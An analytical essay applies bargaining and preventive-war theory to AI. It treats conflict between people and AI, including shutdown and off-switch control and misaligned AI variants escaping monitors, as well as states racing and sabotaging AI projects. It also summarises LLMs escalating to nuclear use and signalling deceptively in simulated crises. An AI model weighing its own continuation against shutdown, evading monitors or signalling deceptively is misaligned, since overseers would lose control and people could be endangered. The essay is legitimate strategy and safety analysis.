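*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also objects that AI systems might well want laws to govern their dealings with one another, but those laws need not protect people. Human societies give animals only the legal protections that suit human values. Hanson's proposal assumes that people would keep their place in the legal system after losing the power to defend it. Mohseni pointed out that somebody would then have to enforce the law on their behalf. If another AI did so, its attitude to people would matter. If enforcement relied instead on a constraint inside the AI being governed, that constraint would be a form of alignment.

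### Where the two-sided model may not fit

When power is very unequal, fewer bargains are acceptable to both sides, but some still are. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 percent of the total, people can still expect about 1 percent of the total from fighting, and the AI prefers peace as long as they get less than about 2 percent. But a small mistake about the odds could eliminate this range, and the AI might not think a gain of 1 percent of the total is worth a negotiation. One reader of the post version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* compared a powerful AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Another doubted that human-level power covers as wide a range as Goldstein assumed. If AI systems pass through that range in a few months, the bargaining model will apply only during those months.

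The tests also need a discount factor for the AI, and nobody knows how to measure one. A system that cares only about finishing its current task may have a δ close to zero, while one with open-ended goals may be more patient than any government. The chance of shutdown complicates the estimate because it makes future benefits less certain, while impatience makes them less valuable. An AI can remove the chance of shutdown by winning, but not its impatience, so two AI systems that seem equally short-sighted may respond differently to the same offer.

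Some of the stakes, such as control of an off-switch, are hard to divide. People might share that control by requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses the switch, or by listing the conditions for its use. These arrangements reduce the AI's risk while leaving people some control. Mohseni's model implies a limit to such compromises, because the more likely people are to use their control to correct an AI, the more the AI has to care about them to accept that control willingly.

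It is also unclear who the two sides would be. Salib and Goldstein thought it plausible that the first human-level AI would behave as a single actor, since millions of copies with the same goal could coordinate. More varied AI systems might struggle to act together, so Goldstein suggested building them on different designs. But people would then have to make peace with many systems. Saklakov conjectured that a single AI that stood to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into a conflict.

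A deal with today's AI systems may also fail to bind the ones that replace them. In another of Mohseni's models, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10 percent of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 15 percent, and the misaligned variants don't displace the aligned ones. If monitors catch only 30 percent, the average penalty falls to 9 percent, which is less than aligned variants give up, and the misaligned variants spread. When the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, there is a tipping point. In the 15 percent example, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

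Humanity also consists of many parties. If AI systems depend on something that several groups can supply, such as chips or electricity, each group has a reason to undercut the others. Mohseni showed that competition between identical suppliers leaves each with only what it would get if bargaining failed, however much the AI needs what they sell. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could demand more, but the benefits might go only to its members.

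## Applying the tests to states competing over AI

Two states competing over AI fit the bargaining model more closely than people and an AI system do, because each state has a government, territory and armed forces. The rising side is the state about to gain much more capable AI, and the declining side is its rival.

The largest shift analysts discuss is a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this as a state's ability to get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI would make such an advantage possible, but think a rival might fear it enough to attack first.

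### A decisive advantage as one large jump

If two states have even odds and one is about to become unbeatable, that state's probability of winning, *p*, rises by 0.5. This makes war certain between patient states unless the war would destroy at least a third of the total. The rising state could promise to treat its rival well, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

A shift of this size could happen quickly if AI systems took over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagined 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. States that revise their agreements annually would then face ten years of change in one bargaining period, even if each new model were only slightly better than the last.

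By Krainin's test, a slowly growing lead is safer than a fast-growing one if governments are impatient enough. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years and war would destroy a fifth of the total, war is certain if the yearly δ is 0.99 but not if it is 0.95. A slow rise also gives the rival time to copy the leader's methods or find allies, which may reduce the total shift.

If the rival will catch up, the leader also has a reason to attack. Suppose AI raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, but the rival later restores even odds. If war would destroy a fifth of the total and both states are patient, the rival can expect 0.4 from fighting now, and the leader can secure 0.64 by force at the peak of its lead. These add up to more than 1, so war is certain. If the rival did nothing, the leader would attack at its peak, because afterwards the rival could secure 0.4, leaving the leader at most 0.6.

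This applies only if the lead lasts long enough to win a war. A state with a six-month lead may never have a 0.8 chance of winning a war that would take two years.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already deterred from trying to dominate others through AI because they can expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

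They described a ladder of possible attacks. A rival might begin by spying on developers, then secretly sabotage the project, for example by getting an insider to alter the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities.

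Protecting a project from all of this is hard. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site during construction.

They wanted governments to keep this vulnerability on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. Governments could also agree on what each step of the ladder means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that a rival would not mistake an ordinary AI service for an attempt at domination.

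The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI project acts before the rival has attacked anyone. Sabotage is therefore a limited form of preventive war, and the threat of sabotage works like the threat against visible arming. It deters an AI project only if the threatening state can detect the project in time and is likely enough to stop it.

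### Nuclear war and sabotage compared

Suppose two very patient states are equally likely to win a war, AI will raise one state's probability of winning, *p*, to 0.9, and they share any bargaining surplus equally. Each now gets half of the total. The table shows the declining state's expected share of the undamaged total.

| How much war would destroy | From war now | From peace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
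| A tenth, before and after the jump | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Nine tenths, before and after the jump | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Nine tenths before the jump, a tenth after it | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The first row represents a conventional war, which the declining side would start. In the second row, both states have nuclear weapons that AI cannot defeat. There, the inefficiency condition fails by a wide margin, and the jump reduces the declining side's share by only 0.04, because even a much stronger state would suffer heavy losses in a nuclear war.

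In the third row, AI will let the rising side neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons. The declining side still prefers peace to a nuclear war now, although its share will fall from 0.50 to 0.14. War would be certain only if the rising side could later secure more than 0.95 of the total by force.

Sabotage gives the declining side a much less destructive way to act. Like shutting down an AI system, it resembles a war with a very low *d*, so even a small shift could justify it. But the one-jump test assumes that the attack settles the dispute. Sabotage may not, so comparing the payoffs directly is better.

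Suppose sabotage lowers the declining side's payoff by 0.02 and has a 60 percent chance of stopping the jump for good. In the third row, sabotage without escalation is worth 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.336, compared with 0.14 from doing nothing. The declining side would gain from sabotage even if it carried a 68 percent risk of nuclear war. In the second row, sabotage without escalation is worth 0.464, compared with 0.46 from doing nothing, so a 1 percent risk of nuclear war is enough to deter it.

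Nuclear weapons can discourage sabotage as well as war, as long as both states expect the weapons to remain effective. If AI threatens to make the weapons ineffective, the declining state may take large risks to prevent that.

The threat of sabotage may still fail to deter the rising side. In the third row, a successful project would raise its share from 0.50 to 0.86. If the project costs 0.05 and has a 40 percent chance of surviving sabotage, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, which exceeds the cost, so the rising side goes ahead. Leaving aside the risk of escalation, sabotage would have to succeed at least 86 percent of the time to deter the project. With a lower success rate, one state keeps building and the other keeps attacking, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate.

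Sabotage that only delays a project would also have to be repeated. If a state attacked once a year and each attack carried a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the risk over twenty years would be about a third.

### Whether leaders would act

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubted that a government would start a war over AI in the near future. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, does not yet exist, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless research.

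Their doubt is consistent with the tests, which use the expected size of an uncertain jump, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. If leaders see a 5 percent chance that a rival will soon gain 0.5 in *p*, the expected shift is 0.025. Between patient states, a shift of that size makes war certain only if the war would destroy less than about 2.5 percent of the total.

But leaders could change their minds quickly. If a demonstration convinced them that the chance was 50 percent, the expected shift would be 0.25, even though the rival's AI had improved no faster than before. Rendall and colleagues thought that governments might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, especially if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also feared that an AI race would make war more likely over Taiwan, which produces a large share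 of the world's advanced chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. These cases show that people can seriously consider preventive war when they expect a rival to gain a new weapon, but they don't show that governments usually carry it out.

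It is also unclear whether an attack would work. Rendall and colleagues noted that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no obvious data centre to attack. There may also be less reason to attack. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, the second row of the table is more realistic than the third.

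Uncertainty can favour war as well as peace. AI capability is harder to assess than a stock of planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently. One might also enter a crisis unaware that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. Both could then expect to win, which is the problem of private information that Fearon described.

The three risks in the paper's title are that a rival wins the race, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of AI altogether. The third changes the bargaining problem because a state's AI could harm its rival even if the state keeps its promises. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything for both states. A rival with half of the total loses 0.05 in expectation, and even a generous promise to share the benefits does not reduce that loss. The rival would lose 0.02 by attempting sabotage,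 but a 60 percent chance of success would reduce its expected loss from the project by 0.03. To prevent the attack, the leader would have to show both that its AI was safe and that its intentions were good.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. This is hard because a government's current behavior may be weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and because its leaders and their aims may change.

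In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and its rival must decide whether to attack first. A promise of restraint holds only if the stronger state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and it would lose 10 from a damaged reputation, it will promise restraint, wait until it is strong enough, and break its word. Other countries might not be able to punish it by then, and its own voters might not want to.

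Spending money to prove good intentions does not solve the problem. A restrained government would pay to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding it. The rival therefore could not tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

A deposit is more promising because the state loses it only if it breaks the promise. Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be very large, and AI might create so much wealth that even a large loss would no longer matter. A state with a decisive advantage might also take the chips back by force.

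The strongest guarantee would make an attack impossible. For example, a state could build AI systems that refuse to help with one, or weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Its rivals would need to know that these limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the state had no secret systems without them. They would also have to worry about what the permitted systems might invent, since ordinary scientific research can produce new weapons.

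Some weaker measures are available now. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest thought no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also cause alarm by making such weapons seem close.

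A state can demonstrate restraint more easily when its rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose both states are patient and equally likely to win a war, war would destroy a tenth of the total, and a decisive advantage would raise *p* to 1. The rival can expect 0.45 from fighting now. It would receive at most 0.10 from a state that used its advantage, but could receive 0.55 from one that never gained the advantage or chose not to use it.

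If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming, it must be at least 78 percent confident that the other state will show restraint to prefer peace. If it thinks the advantage has only a one-in-four chance of coming, 11 percent is enough. These figures are low estimates, because they assume that the rival gets the whole bargaining surplus. They support the claim by Patell and Guest that modest reassurance could prevent a war under realistic uncertainty, even though it would fail if the rival were certain that the advantage was coming.

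The promise may not have to last for ever, since the rival might eventually catch up. But a leader that expects to lose its advantage has more reason to use it while it can. Patell and Guest extended their model to allow for this, with an aggressive state that fears its rival will develop powerful AI of its own.

### Racing when both sides would share a catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race in which each state chooses when to deploy very powerful AI. Deploying the AI costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*. Otherwise, both states lose *D*, whichever deployed it. The second state receives a share *S* of the value, which Tan expected to be close to zero.

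The first state to deploy can expect

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. A state prefers to go first if *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is.

Suppose *S* = 0, *π* = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100. A state then prefers to go first if *V* is above 20, but expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above 120. Tan called the range between these values the "suicide region". If *V* is 60, the expected payoff is −30 for going first and −50 for going second, so each state tries to go first. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

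A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, going first reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. In this example, that covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first for any positive *V*.

These results assume that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If neither deployed, each would receive 0, which is better than −30. Tan contrasted the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect peace and a larger catastrophe does deter it from striking. States in Tan's model cannot attack each other's projects, so the disagreement with the idea of deterrence by sabotage is largely about whether a state can stop its rival.

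Fearon's account of commitment problems leads to a different argument, that the danger is a preventive war before either state has superintelligence. Satellites can show how many data centres a state has, but not which algorithms they run, so its rivals may also misjudge how close it is to superintelligence.

In Tan's model, *V* moves unpredictably over time, but its path does not affect the thresholds, which depend only on the payoffs at the moment of deployment. Speed matters indirectly because safety research takes time. If *π* = 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) after *t* years of research, it reaches about 0.5 after 7 years and 0.9 after 23. As *π* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the suicide region in the example shrinks from 20–120 to about 11–22.

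Speed may also determine how much the second state gets. If the second state can catch up and get 30 percent of the value, going first becomes attractive only when *V* is above 50, rather than 20. If it gets about 45 percent, the threshold rises to 220. That is also the point at which deployment would benefit the two states taken together, so the suicide region disappears.

For patient states, Fearon's argument depends more on the size of the shift than on its speed. But a slow rise gives rivals time to catch up, which makes a lasting decisive advantage less likely. If rivals will always be able to retaliate effectively, they have less to fear from a broken promise.

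Tan proposed a treaty in which the winner would share its gains. This would reduce the rush to deploy, but the model treats *S* as fixed, whereas a state with a decisive advantage could stop sharing, so Fearon's commitment problem remains. Tan also proposed a large deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. A full solution would require a deposit of twice *D*. Tan acknowledged that this was impossible if *D* was the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help.

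Monitoring could calm the race while both states were far from success. Tan expected less stability near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how three language models behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, without telling the opponent that it was unintended.

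The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. They never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. This greater escalation resembles the choice of a declining side in the last period before a jump in power, when waiting means accepting defeat. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

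In every game between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. This is weak support for the theory because much of the reasoning came from the scenario. The text given to the rising side included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", which the models playing the games repeated. In the bargaining model, a rising side normally gains by waiting. A side with only a brief opportunity is about to decline, even if the scenario describes it as rising.

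The games are also weak evidence about real governments. The models had no citizens to protect and faced no generals or voters who might object. They were playing to win, and their training data probably included much Cold War writing on nuclear strategy. They used nuclear weapons in almost every game, although no government has used one in war since 1945. Payne suggested that this difference might partly reflect the models' lack of human fear, but also warned that eighty years may be too short to show how people would behave under enough pressure. The results are more relevant to governments that might ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, since the same model was cautious in some scenarios and extremely aggressive in others.
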